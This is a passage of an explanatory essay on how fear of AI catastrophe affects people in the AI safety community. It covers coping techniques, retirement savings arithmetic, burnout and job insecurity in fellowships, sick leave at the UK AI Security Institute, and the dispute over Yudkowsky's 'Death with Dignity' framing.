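She may also have good reasons to distrust reassurance. Tobes remembers an accomplished government economist saying in a Westminster pub in January 2020 that the authorities were overreacting to a virus in China. Tobes had half-formed doubts but said nothing, and felt slightly reassured. For someone like Francesca, whose difficulty is that the experts disagree, reviewing the arguments again can even become a form of checking, in which she settles the question on Sunday evening and reopens it on Monday when a famous professor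 disagrees.

Weighing the evidence can still help, because people often base much weaker beliefs on their fear of extinction. Someone may have good reason to believe that AI could kill everyone, but not that they are letting people die by taking Sunday off. Greenberg suggests that people who feel guilty about rest ask whether they have broken a moral standard, and whether they think everyone has a duty to work 80 hours a week. He also thinks anyone certain of doom is overconfident. A therapist can examine these weaker beliefs without arguing about the client's p(doom).

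Greenberg recommended techniques for managing the fear itself without changing the estimate of danger. One comes from David Burns, who helped popularise CBT. Burns noticed that patients sometimes resisted treatment because they thought the therapist wanted to remove an emotion completely. So he asks them to imagine a magic dial that controls how strongly they feel the emotion, and to choose a setting.

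Rodriguez had just been defending intense fear as proportionate to the truth when Greenberg asked her this question. She immediately answered that she would turn her fear down a lot, though not to zero. The question works because the size of a danger doesn't determine a correct amount of fear. A researcher can believe there is a 30% chance of catastrophe and still ask whether her fourth hour of dread that day helps anyone.

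The other technique is acceptance, a term Greenberg used carefully because it sounds like giving up. His example was a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of survival if she does everything right. She can stop telling herself that this cannot be happening and still take every treatment that might help. He compared the benefit to how people feel about money. Someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 to a scam is miserable about the remaining $7,000, while someone who had $4,000 and received $3,000 is delighted with the same sum. A person who still takes a long, ordinary life for granted will experience each alarming headline as a new loss, and changing that expectation makes each loss smaller. A commenter on Ivanov's post had proposed much the same thing, calling it resetting the "0 point".

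Greenberg and his co-author drew on more than 20 established therapies for their book, but Rodriguez said that neither she nor Greenberg has special expertise in treating people who fear extinction. Nobody seems to have tested these techniques on such people in a trial. Some anecdotal evidence supports the idea behind them, that distress can fall while the belief stays the same. In 2021 a PhD student in machine learning told Tobes that AI was going to kill him, that it was horrifying, and that his lab treated the subject as science fiction. A year later he had quit the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. Tobes had suspected in 2021 that lockdown loneliness was part of the problem, and the student's recovery fits that suspicion.

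### Pensions

Pensions have become the standard example of how expecting catastrophe changes people's lives. The title of Tobes's post comes from a party in London in 2022. A cheerful alignment researcher there told him that nobody at his organisation paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need one. The best-known case is Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares still has the retirement account he opened at Google but stopped paying into it about ten years ago. He now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

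Such a choice need not come from fear. Soares said that he did everything he could to prevent the catastrophe and did not think it inevitable. He cited a 1948 essay in which C. S. Lewis wrote that the atomic bomb should find people playing tennis rather than cowering, and said he would like it to find them lobbying for treaties. Pujol (2026), in *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, points out that Elon Musk also told people in January not to worry about retirement, but out of optimism, so both optimists and pessimists can end up without retirement savings.

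Arithmetic can partly settle whether a forecast justifies the choice. Suppose a woman divides a fixed sum between spending now and spending in retirement. Her savings earn no interest, and each doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her happiness in either period. Let *s* be the probability that she will live to retire in a world where money still matters. She should save the share *x* that maximizes log(1 − *x*) + *s* log(*x*), which is *x* = *s* / (1 + *s*).

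| Chance that she will need the money | Best share to save |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 17% |

A gloomy forecast therefore justifies saving less, but saving nothing makes sense only if she is sure she won't need the money or has a much better use for it now. Interest or tax relief would not change these shares, because in this model either adds the same amount to her happiness in retirement whatever share she saves. Soares kept his old account and may have other savings, so his decision is less extreme than it sounds.

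Members of the community have made the same argument without the algebra. In November, Annapurna (2026) asked LessWrong, *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* Both early commenters argued against stopping. One wrote that people who see an 80% chance of being dead in two years still need a plan for the other 20%, because in that case they have their whole lives ahead of them. The other thought that anyone who feared ending up in a permanent underclass should want more savings. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* noted that Americans can often withdraw retirement money early, and that the law protects much of it in bankruptcy.

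Another commenter there regretted every pension contribution they had ever made. They had changed their mind within a week in February 2024, mainly because of Google's new model, Gemini 1.5. They said their estimate of the most likely date had hardly moved, but the latest plausible dates had come closer. They were right to consider the latest dates, because a pension pays off only if AI develops slowly or turns out well. But one week of product news is weak evidence about AI in the 2050s.

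Tobes's own thoughts look more like fear. In March 2023 he put his p(doom) at "maybe like 20%", which in the simple model would lower the best share to save from 50% to 44%. Three months later he hosted an event where guests stuck notes on a chart to show their forecasts, and several gave a 75% chance that everyone would be killed in around seven years. Looking at the chart, he thought about drones, the flash of a bomb and whether his pension was a waste of money, though by his own estimate of the risk it wasn't.

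Calm people may not have done the calculation either. If everyone in an office pays the minimum into their pension, some of them have probably just copied their colleagues.

### Shelters, children and degrees

Other precautions are harder to classify. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026) is a Chinese reprint of an older Business Insider report by Rob Price about an AI safety researcher, identified by the pseudonym Henry. Henry thought there was a roughly 50% chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within a few years. He had sworn off dating to concentrate on his work and gave a third of his income to AI safety charities. Those choices follow from how important he thinks the work is, and he might make them without feeling afraid.

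He was also building a shelter against engineered diseases, a pressurised tent with air filters and three years' food, for less than $10,000. Given his p(doom), this could be sensible insurance. A precaution is more likely to be sensible if it lets the person stop thinking about the danger, as a smoke alarm does for most people. Henry later decided to buy land in California for something more permanent. That may have been a reasonable improvement, or he may have been seeking more reassurance, like a nervous flyer checking the weather report.

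The decision to have children involves several motives. Rodriguez's conflict was about time. She chose to have a child and had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80-hour weeks. Other parents fear for the child. One commenter on Ivanov's post learned how serious the threat might be only after having a second child, and could not stop feeling responsible for the children's future suffering, despite calling the feeling irrational. By then no forecast could help with the decision, and the commenter was left only with guilt.

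By the autumn of 2026, such fears had spread well beyond the community. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder walking home after dropping her children at elementary school. She was scrolling through AI insiders' warnings about extinction and stopped abruptly in the street.

Putting off having children because of a forecast is riskier than pausing retirement savings. Someone who stops paying into a pension at 36 can start again at 40 and lose a modest amount, but a woman who delays having children for those four years may find that the forecast has changed and she can no longer conceive. Leading forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025 and shortened them again in 2026, so the latest estimate alone is not a strong enough reason for a choice that is so hard to reverse.

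There is less evidence about education. The essay *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event* suggests that people who expect the world to change forever find it hard to care about getting a degree, but this is a general observation about believers. The PhD student whom Tobes met did leave his course, though his isolation in the lab may have mattered as much as his forecast. A degree takes years to finish and its benefits come over decades, so short timelines are a real argument against starting one. Alex was also thinking of giving up flossing, but short timelines don't justify that, because even five years is long enough to develop toothache.

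## Burnout and the conditions of the work

In Greenberg's survey, 59% of respondents had some experience of burnout, but that figure doesn't show what caused it. Some members of the community blame long hours and the admiration they earn. Others think people burn out when they stop believing that their work will help, or when they constantly have to look for their next contract. The right remedy depends on the cause. A funder who pays for extra holidays will waste the money if staff have lost hope, and a talk about reasons for hope is little use to a researcher whose grant is about to run out.

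### Long hours and the admiration they earn

One of Greenberg's respondents complained that they almost never felt they had done enough. In the August forum discussion of his figures, someone who hoped to enter AI safety gave a reason to expect the same feeling in that field, saying that it has too few people and that its backlog keeps growing as frontier labs race ahead.

Effective altruism adds a moral standard that is almost impossible to meet. *EA is bad for mental health and I'm tired of pretending it's not* blames the movement's emphasis on maximising, the idea that people should do the most good they can and not merely a lot of good. Both very committed members and people who have read a single article may end up feeling inadequate. Someone who promises to do as much good as possible, rather than a fixed amount such as giving away a tenth of her income, breaks that promise every time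 she goes to bed with energy left. The piece suggests that the movement discuss whether it wants to promote maximising, and that its introductory handbook include examples of people with balanced lives.

Competition for status can push hours up further. It may take years to find out whether alignment research was any good, but colleagues can immediately see who is answering messages late at night, so long hours are a convenient way to show commitment. They are also wasteful, because if everyone in an office goes from 50 hours a week to 60, nobody looks more committed than before. The member who started the August discussion proposed that the field reward "hardcoreness" less.

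Greenberg's survey fits this explanation fairly well, since trouble switching off from work was the most common complaint and more than half of respondents felt guilty. But people also have trouble switching off because they think their work is failing or their contract is about to end. A record of hours worked would be the obvious evidence, but nobody seems to have published one for AI safety.

Hours may matter less than whether people feel free to stop. A newcomer who commented on *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* found the community much less supportive than other technical fields and wondered whether to stay. The newcomer did not expect to solve alignment and so felt no obligation to work on it, but suspected that the same atmosphere would do more harm to someone who did feel obliged. A researcher who thinks people could die if she leaves may find even a 40-hour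 week oppressive.

### Losing hope that the work will help

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that burnout and depression in the field usually come from a lack of hope, not overwork. It says people are working on something they don't expect to succeed, and they believe they will die if it fails.

This can happen even when the work is worthwhile. Much AI safety research probably won't make a difference, but would matter enormously if it did. Suppose a researcher will complete five projects in her career, each with an independent 5% chance of making a real difference. The chance that none of them will is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Someone who multiplies the small chance of success by the number of lives at stake may still consider this an excellent career. But to the researcher it will probably feel like one failure after another because, as the post points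 out, people did not evolve to find expected value motivating.

The post's main evidence is that many people its author knows took weeks or months off and then had exactly the same problem. It concludes that they were not suffering from overwork. That doesn't follow, because someone who burns out on 70-hour weeks, rests for a month and returns to the same hours would probably burn out again. It would be more informative to know how these people felt in their third week away, when overworked people should have been recovering and people who had lost hope would have had more time to dwell on it. The author may also hear mostly from people whom rest didn't help, since those who came back refreshed had less reason to talk about it.

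Greenberg's figures are another reason to doubt the word "usually". Only 29% of his respondents ticked hopelessness or depression, about half as many as ticked burnout. Even if all of them also ticked burnout, about half of the people with burnout did not tick hopelessness or depression, and the real share is probably higher. The comparison is imperfect, because a researcher can lose faith in her project without calling herself hopeless, and many respondents may not have worked on AI. But it suggests that loss of hope is one cause of burnout among several.

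Hopelessness is also a symptom of depression, and the author offers two ways to tell whether it is the cause or the result. One is to ask whether other plans seem hopeless too. If a person feels as gloomy about her choir and her kitchen renovation as she does about alignment research, depression is probably affecting her view of everything. The other is to compare when the pessimism and the misery began. If someone thought for years that AI safety would probably fail and felt fine, this winter's misery probably has another cause.

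Either test can mislead. A researcher who thinks the world will end in three years has reason to see no point in a new kitchen, so hopelessness about AI can spread to her other plans even if she isn't depressed. A belief may also take years to affect someone emotionally, as it did for Tobes.

When the hopelessness really is about the work, the author first advises checking whether it is justified, and stopping if the work is too unlikely to help. Loss of hope differs from the other proposed causes because it may be an accurate judgment of the project, whereas exhausted people may be doing very valuable research. If the project still looks worthwhile, the author recommends finding a way of working on it that is enjoyable in itself, so that the days are not wasted even if the outcome is bad. The author is less careful about treatment, and tells readers that exercise, meditation and medication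 are unlikely to fix hopelessness. That is one person's impression, and a reader with depression could take it as a reason to avoid something that would help.

One commenter replied that hopelessness was common in animal welfare work too, and that it could be contagious. Animal welfare campaigners do not expect to die if their campaigns fail. If they burn out as often as alignment researchers do, discouraging work may be enough to cause burnout, and the fear of dying may add little.

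### Short fellowships and repeated applications

In the August discussion, Zsolt Kelly Bene compared Greenberg's figures with those for PhD students and postdocs. He suspected that the two groups looked alike at least partly because both have insecure jobs. To support this, he collected figures from the MATS fellowship programme and studies of the field's job market.

One study estimated that organisations describing themselves as working on AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. People who run training programmes expected research fellowships to offer 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026, and other fellowships about 300. A fellowship may last only a few weeks and one person can do two in a year, so there are fewer fellows at any one time than places in a year. But the number of places gives a rough idea of the competition for jobs afterwards. If the workforce grew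 by 30% a year, the rate found for non-technical organisations, it would add about 330 jobs, or one for every seven research fellowships. The estimate of 1,100 staff may be too low by a few thousand. If the workforce were 4,000, the same growth rate would add one job for every two fellowships.

Fellowships are hard to get. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants around 2024 and has accepted only 4% to 7% more recently. In a comment on Arb Research's assessment of another programme, AI Safety Camp, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd wrote that many of the applicants MATS rejected were proficient researchers without better options. Someone who makes ten applications, each with a 15% chance, has a 20% chance of being turned down every time. At 5%, that rises to 60%. In practice the same strong candidates often receive several offers, so the odds are worse for everyone else.

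Those who get in soon have to apply for something else. According to Kidd, 63% of past participants applied for funding as independent researchers as soon as the programme ended, to continue for at least four more months. He described them as "effectively self-employed". MATS now reports that about three quarters of its fellows go on to an extension of six to twelve months. In 2024, fellows who wanted an extension first had to win an outside grant, typically from Open Philanthropy or the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund that supports individual researchers.

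When MATS followed up with one group of 18 fellows five months after their extension, three of them (17%) were unemployed. Six others were doing independent research, four were in PhD programmes and three worked at established organisations. Even if the 18 had been a random sample, the true unemployment rate could have been anywhere from about 4% to 41%. It is also unclear how financially secure the six independent researchers were, because some people do such work on a generous grant and others on their savings. MATS said the unemployment was partly due to a shortage of safety jobs for the researchers who wanted one.

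A larger dataset is less worrying. Among 647 people who had completed one of nine fairly advanced fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. But the data do not cover people who applied repeatedly and never got in, who probably had the hardest time.

MATS also says about 80% of its alumni are still in AI safety. Kelly Bene thinks many of them are moving between temporary positions, but the figure could also mean that most have found permanent jobs. 80,000 Hours has been collecting data on people's careers since 2024, which might settle the question, but as far as Bene could tell in August, it had not published how many of those people were in stable employment.

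Jobs in AI safety are scarce even though the field has wealthy funders. In late 2025, hiring managers and funders told MATS about organisations that hired only senior people who needed almost no supervision. Frontier labs mostly filled their vacancies internally. A beginner may therefore need a job to get the experience that employers require. Fellowships supply that experience, but many last only nine to twelve weeks, or three to five months. Kelly Bene acknowledged that some fellowships pay well, but thought fellows were in one respect less secure than postdocs, whose funding usually lasts for years.

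Insecurity could lead to burnout indirectly, although none of these figures measures burnout and unemployed applicants have no job to cause it. For example, a fellow may work through every weekend of a twelve-week programme because a good final report could decide whether she has an income in the spring.

Kelly Bene wanted more research on this because, if the career path is causing the trouble, funders and employers could improve it for everyone at once, whereas a therapist has to help people one by one. He added that good practices are easier to adopt while a field is young.

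### How to tell the causes apart

Each explanation leads to different expectations about who burns out and what helps them:

| Main cause | Who should burn out most | Effect of a month off | Effect of a permanent contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwork | People who work the longest hours | Recovery, until the long hours resume | Little, unless hours fall |
| Loss of hope | People who doubt that their project will help, even if they work short hours | Little | Little |
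| Insecurity | People whose funding is about to end | Little, and perhaps more worry if the month is unpaid | Clear improvement |

The causes are hard to separate because one can bring on another. People on short contracts work late to win the next one, and tired people start to doubt their research. The definition of burnout adds to the difficulty because it includes a sense of achieving little. On a questionnaire based on that definition, burnt-out people will almost inevitably show less faith in their work. To avoid measuring the same thing twice, researchers should test whether people who doubt their work are more exhausted.

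One participant in the August discussion asked what distinguished the respondents with the fewest problems. Greenberg's team could start to answer this by asking respondents about their working hours, months of funding left and confidence in the project, and comparing the answers with how exhausted they are. Asking the same people every few months would be better still, because it would show whether longer hours or falling confidence usually came before exhaustion, and so whether overwork or loss of hope was the more likely cause.

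A funder could test the effect of insecure funding. It could choose 100 researchers, pay them all the same monthly amount, and draw lots to decide which 50 are promised two years of funding and which 50 must reapply every six months. The two groups should begin with similar opinions about AI and similar working habits. If those with two-year grants were much less exhausted after a year, the longer grants would be the likely reason. If they also worked shorter hours, that would suggest that insecurity had been causing the overwork. Drawing lots to decide who gets any funding would be a worse test, because the winners would gain hope and status as well as an income.

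A funder can't randomly assign hope, but bad news about AI reaches people in every kind of job at the same time. When the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines in November, researchers with permanent contracts and moderate hours heard about it too. If they had become more exhausted over the following weeks without working longer, that would have been evidence for the loss-of-hope explanation. Departure counts would be less useful, since some people resign in protest over safety rather than from exhaustion.

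### Sick leave at the AI Security Institute

In the best-known report of strain at a single workplace, the Financial Times wrote on 22 September 2026 that several staff members at Britain's AISI had taken leave because of mental health difficulties or had received professional counselling (summarised by the Korean journalist 이, 2026, in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가*, "Are we making a monster?"). Four people with knowledge of the matter linked the trouble to intense testing before the release of new models, and also mentioned the technology's rapid spread and sharply rising abilities.

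Testing a model before release can easily lead to overwork. The company decides when to launch, and the testers have to fit their work into whatever time remains. A more capable model also gives them more to test. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI, the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The testing may have taken much longer, since it could have begun before the announcement. But a team that reports so soon after a launch probably can't postpone much of its work to rest.

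Alarm at what the models can do is harder to classify. A tester who watches a model complete a dangerous task may become more frightened but also more convinced that her job matters. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings on Mythos, so its staff have better evidence than most people in AI safety that somebody uses their work. They could still lose hope if they thought companies would release the models whatever the tests found. The four sources' reported remarks concern workload and the pace of AI, which is not enough to show that anyone had stopped believing in the work.

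Insecurity seems a less likely cause here. The British government has backed the institute with £360 million, whereas its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. Strain caused mainly by a shortage of money would be more likely at the American centre. However, a large budget doesn't guarantee everyone a permanent contract, and some AISI staff may well worry about their next job.

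The report does not establish that AISI has an unusual problem. "Several" people could be a worrying share of a small team or an ordinary number for a large office, and stress leads to sick leave in many other workplaces. The sources were also explaining why other people had become unwell. A manager who knows the release schedule may blame it, though the employee might have said that the work made an older difficulty worse. To judge whether testing was responsible, one would want to know how many people took leave before and after each major release, and how those numbers compared with those in other government departments under similar pressure.

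### Starting a career far from the field's centres

AISI staff at least have colleagues who understand the work. *Mental health on the (AI) periphery* (makataomu, LessWrong, 30 November 2026) describes trying to enter the field from a region with little access to its networks. makataomu wrote it mainly for other people in the same position. The author had been prone to low self-esteem and depressive feelings for many years, including suicidal thoughts, and had neglected their mental health.

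The author kept mistaking signs of illness for failures of discipline or productivity. A depressed person may get little done, decide she is lazy and draw up a stricter timetable. This leaves her less time to rest, and when she can't keep to it, her failure seems like further proof of laziness. People in other professions make the same mistake, but it is especially easy to make in a community that admires hard work and believes little time is left. makataomu adds that a person's culture can make it harder to notice that the problem is real and that they need help.

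Distance from the centres may make such trouble harder to spot. If a fellow in London stops coming to lunch, a mentor may ask why, but someone applying from home can struggle for months before anybody in the field notices. One participant in the August discussion wrote that it was "a bit crazymaking" to think about AI safety outside the San Francisco Bay Area, because the people nearby offered so little support or understanding. Distance also has advantages, since friends who don't work on AI can talk about other things and have no influence over grants.

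This account does not fit neatly under any single proposed cause. The author was looking for a way into the field, so insecurity may well have added to the strain, and judging oneself by productivity is part of the culture of overwork. But the depressive feelings went back many years, and AI safety may have had little to do with how they began. A survey would probably have counted the author as a distressed person in AI safety without showing how much of the distress predated their involvement.

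The author put off writing the post for about six months, partly because their short timelines seemed to leave so little time and partly because they weren't sure anyone would benefit. Their timelines were still short in November, but they had decided that people can improve their lives fairly quickly. They also wished they could have read something similar a year earlier.

Simple arithmetic supports that change of mind. Suppose poor mental health has reduced someone's output to 70% of what it could be, and a month off for treatment would raise it to 90%. She loses 0.7 months of full output while she is away and gains 0.2 in each month afterwards, so she makes up the loss in three and a half months. If the treatment has only an even chance of working, the average gain is half as large and the loss takes seven months to make up. That is still shorter than most people's timelines, and the calculation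 leaves out the benefit to her of feeling better.

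## Despair and the dispute over how to face it

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard to. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic understood the danger and held back, he expected Facebook's AI researchers to destroy the world about a year later. He suggested that people working on the problem stop setting their hearts on survival and help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

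Yudkowsky nearly accepted the belief behind despair, that nothing one can do will prevent the catastrophe, and his proposal was an attempt to stay motivated anyway. Most people who answered him also wanted to keep working and refused to pretend that things were fine. They disagreed about what a person in this position should feel and whether he should have said such things in public.

### How dignity points work

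*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* begins with the claim that people who badly want an outcome but see no decent chance of it often do nothing, even when some action would help a little. They might give up alignment research and lie in bed depressed, or spend a technology company's salary on short-term pleasures. Ideally they would change their psychology, but people who try rarely succeed.

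Yudkowsky's solution was to change the goal to one that a person could reach. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival. If the probability of survival is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds is worth one bit. Someone who raises the probability from *p*₁ to *p*₂ therefore earns log₂ of the ratio of the new odds to the old odds, in bits of dignity.

| Chance of survival | Odds | Gain in bits | Expected lives saved, out of 8 billion |
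|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% to 0.002% | 1:99,999 to 1:49,999 | 1.00 | 80,000 |
| 1% to 2% | 1:99 to 1:49 | 1.01 | 80 million |
| 50% to 51% | 1:1 to 1.04:1 | 0.06 | 80 million |
| 50% to 67% | 1:1 to 2:1 | 1.00 | 1.3 billion |

Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% earns almost 18 times as many bits as raising it from 50% to 51%, although both save the same number of people in expectation. Dignity is therefore a poor measure of how much good someone has done. It still ranks projects correctly, because from any given starting point the project that raises the probability most also earns the most bits. The log scale only changes how large the achievement looks. A researcher who has raised the chance of survival from 1% to 2% may feel that she has failed, since everyone will probably still die, but in bits she has done as well as someone in a luckier world who raised it from 50% to 67%.

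Yudkowsky went back to the ordinary probability of survival when deciding how hard to work. He had pushed himself hardest, and burnt himself out to some degree, when the chances seemed about even and effort could change them most. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard and thought he could be kind to himself. Anna Salamon, whose advice Scammell and DivineMango also collected, made the general point more cautiously, saying that AI may be an emergency, but for most people it isn't the kind in which exhausting themselves now does more good than working at a sustainable pace.

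Bits also add up, so enough dignified projects would mean that humanity survives. Ten bits would raise a 0.1% chance of survival to about 50%. Yudkowsky conceded this but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects worth a few bits each, and much more bad news.

Yudkowsky worried about self-deception as much as idleness. Someone with a doubtful plan may decide to act as if it will work, because otherwise everyone dies anyway. He replied that people never stop at one such assumption. If a plan needs five separate things to be true and each has a 30% chance, all five will be true about once in 400 times. The planner is then almost certainly preparing for a world that doesn't exist, and may miss a lucky development in the real one. By the same standard, he ruled out lying to supporters about how much hope there was, and breaking ethical rules for schemes that wouldn't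 save anyone. He did allow for a breakdown, preferably in private or with a trusted friend.

He was harsher about plans than this argument required. He wrote that in a field as new and treacherous as alignment, a plan that seems at first to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in real life. A reader who took this literally would have struggled to find any project that earned a point. He compared the field to rocketry and computer security, but gave no count of plans that had looked promising and failed.

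### The April Fools' question

The post's April 1 date gave frightened readers a reason to dismiss it. At the end, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fools' joke. Yudkowsky answers that of course it is, then calls it a preview of what he might need to say if matters ever got that desperate. When the reader asks which of these answers to believe, he replies that they should work out what is true.

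A colleague at MIRI later explained, in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed, that only the title and the answer about April Fools' Day were jokes. Yudkowsky's pessimism was real, and a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought humanity's chances were very low. But MIRI had not given up. It didn't require its researchers to think in terms of dignity, and not all of them shared Yudkowsky's view. When the colleague surveyed them about a year earlier, the five who replied put the chance of a bad outcome between 66% and 98%.

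Readers reacted in opposite ways. One wrote that the post had brought them to tears, and asked how to cope. Another said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, because they could no longer assume that experts would save the world. A third thought that trying to help humanity die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, whatever the odds. People who comment on such a post usually feel strongly about it, so nobody can tell from the comments which reaction was most common. The MIRI colleague advised trying different framings and keeping whichever worked, since minds differ so much.

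### Playing to your outs

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) wrote that he thought Yudkowsky's strategy was right but that "dying with dignity" was a terrible name for it. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill patients who chose to end their lives. To him, it suggested someone peaceful who had stopped fighting.

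He preferred an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind usually can't win by limiting her losses, so she looks for her "outs", the draws that could still win her the game, and plans around drawing one. If two of the 40 cards left in her deck would save her, her chance of drawing one next turn is 5%. But if she will lose with any other card whatever she does, she should plan entirely for that 5%.

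Playing to your outs works in the game because the player knows her deck. One commenter objected that nobody knows humanity's outs. An apparent out may be useless, and people may have thought of only a small share of those that exist. A campaigner might be convinced that humanity's only out is to gain enough time through a smear campaign against a frontier lab. Her campaign could then wreck an out she hadn't noticed, such as an agreement that the lab's safety staff were quietly negotiating.

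Ladish answered that people without an out should spend their time looking for one, and admitted that he didn't know of any. He added that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and would fail. The commenter still worried that a few readers who took the slogan the wrong way could do more harm than the rest did good, because it is much easier to design a plan that does huge damage than one that solves alignment. Ladish called this a legitimate concern, but thought that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out.

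Another commenter imagined 100 people with no shared organisation, each playing to their own outs, and expected their efforts to conflict much of the time. A card player doesn't have this problem because she makes every move for her side.

In the same discussion, one defender of the dignity framing argued that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival at zero, people may still be able to sense which plan is more dignified, even if they can't sense which is more likely to work. Nobody has tested whether people have this ability. "Dignity" seems safer for someone tempted by desperate schemes, while "outs" seems better for someone who has stopped trying. Ladish was very confident only that the dignity framing was bad for him, and somewhat confident that the "outs" framing suited people like him.

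### Feelings, effort and results

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected the idea that long odds should make anyone miserable. In Scammell and DivineMango's summary of his reply, he said people should separate their emotional response from the probability of doom and stop imagining that they are living in a tragedy. He knew of no theorem that requires an ideal agent to be glum about a terrible expected future, and he thought people could assess the situation and do what makes them strongest and happiest.

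He is right about the logic. People can use probability theory to work out what to expect and decision theory to decide what to do about it, but neither determines how they should feel. The situation isn't entirely new. Another LessWrong writer listed the Black Death, the Holocaust and the Cambodian genocide among many times when people had reason to believe they would lose everything. Many of those people surely did despair, so the list is not much evidence that despair is easy to stop.

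Switching off despair may not always be wise. The same guide recommends an older essay in which Yudkowsky argued that sadness about something terrible is rational, and it repeats a warning that ignoring "useless" emotions is not the same as dealing with them. A researcher who says she is calm about a 90% chance of extinction may have followed Turner's advice successfully, or she may have stopped believing the number. One way to find out is to ask what she would do differently if the chance were 10%.

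Soares had written about the same problem well before 2022, in a series of essays called *Replacing Guilt*. He advised readers to accept that they might lose, to stop needing proof that their actions were acceptable, and to use the darkness of the world as motivation. He treated despair as a reminder that there is something worth saving, because people only feel it when there is. He also suggested detaching what he called the "grim-o-meter", so that a person's mood no longer follows the state of the whole world. Ladish had detached his because it wasn't helping him.

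A bleak outlook doesn't motivate everyone. Scammell and DivineMango warn that writing about rising to a great challenge can move a reader who feels helpless to act, but can overwhelm one who already feels overburdened. An exhausted reader probably needs a reason to stop for the evening more than another source of resolve.

In *A Way To Be Okay*, Duncan Sabien (2023) proposed that people count it as victory to have done the best they could, given what they had and where they were. Human extinction would still be a great tragedy, Sabien argued, but it could not "cut at the core" of someone who judged themselves this way. Sabien compared a person's present self to a statue and the part that keeps choosing between options to the sculptor. A researcher who identifies with the statue may feel that she has become a different person when she abandons a line of research, but if she identifies with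 the sculptor, she has only made another choice by the same values.

A reader of *A Way To Be Okay* worried that changing one's victory condition might be a form of self-deception. Soares's essays suggest a stronger objection. He wrote that only what actually happens counts. On this view, a researcher who wants her children to live has not won if they die, however hard she tried.

Sabien could reply that he is separating the outcome from how people judge themselves. A surgeon can grieve for a patient and still correctly believe that she operated well. This is a good answer as long as "the best I could" includes checking whether the work helps. Otherwise a researcher could work diligently on a useless project for years and still believe he had met the standard. The standard also has no upper limit, so someone who already feels guilty about taking Sunday off can always suspect that she could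 have done slightly more. Gretta Duleba's companion essay, which is about presence and acceptance, might help her more.

### Should leaders voice hopelessness in public?

In late 2022 a Stanford student who was about to drop out to work on alignment published *The Alignment Community Is Culturally Broken*. The student had recently been crying about the end of the world, but mainly objected that members kept telling newcomers that their research ability was fixed and that those below some threshold should leave alignment to others. The student thought that nobody could judge a newcomer's ability reliably after a year, and that constantly hearing this message was probably a major cause of burnout.

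One commenter described what happens when a person hears both that the world will burn if nobody stops it and that she will never be good enough to stop it. An afternoon with her family feels like a betrayal, but she doesn't believe she can help either, so she has no acceptable way to spend the time. If she believed only one of these messages, she would still have something to do. She could take up other work that mattered if the world were safe, or at least use her talent if she had any.

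Some readers defended the blunt messages. One former researcher wished he had given up on AI safety earlier, and was glad to have a relaxed, well-paid job in machine learning. Others pointed out that medicine turns away weak candidates at every stage, and that bad alignment work can do harm. But medical schools use exams and grades, whereas the student was objecting to being judged on personal impressions. One commenter had been studying mathematics and computer science for about two hours a day for nearly seven months when they attended a workshop in 2015. A senior member told them there that they were probably not smart enough, but admitted two years later to having been wrong. These anecdotes are a reason to tell beginners honestly how hard the field is, but not to judge them with confidence.

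Another reader asked why the student should trust the community's belief that the world was doomed if its culture was so broken, since the student had probably not worked that belief out from first principles. Other commenters replied that plenty of machine learning experts outside the community were worried too, though their median estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome were between 2% and 10%.

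What leaders should say is a harder question. Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried for a while to avoid panicking people, and that it hadn't helped much. He thought people were more likely to survive if they could discuss the danger plainly, and that nobody would believe a movement that had lied to keep spirits up. His MIRI colleague added that high and low estimates of p(doom) are both claims about the world, so pessimists should not face stricter rules than optimists.

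A numerical example supports the colleague. Suppose five researchers put p(doom) at 80% and five put it at 20%, for an average of 50%. If four of the pessimists keep quiet to protect morale, the average of the public estimates falls to 30%, and a government that relies on that figure will underestimate how worried its experts are.

But hopeless talk can harm safety work. Ladish had spoken to a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail, though Ladish didn't know how large the effect was. Another participant said some people felt "hung out to dry" because Yudkowsky dismissed nearly every approach without saying what they should do instead. Prominent pessimists may also make the whole field seem gloomier than it is. The alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed in 2024 overestimated how pessimistic their colleagues were.

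Honesty is a strong justification for Yudkowsky publishing a probability of survival and his reasons for it, but it didn't require him to tell readers which emotional goal to adopt. His MIRI colleague said he would not recommend the dignity framing to everyone doing good work. A leader who believes survival is 5% likely can say so, explain why, and name three projects she would still fund.

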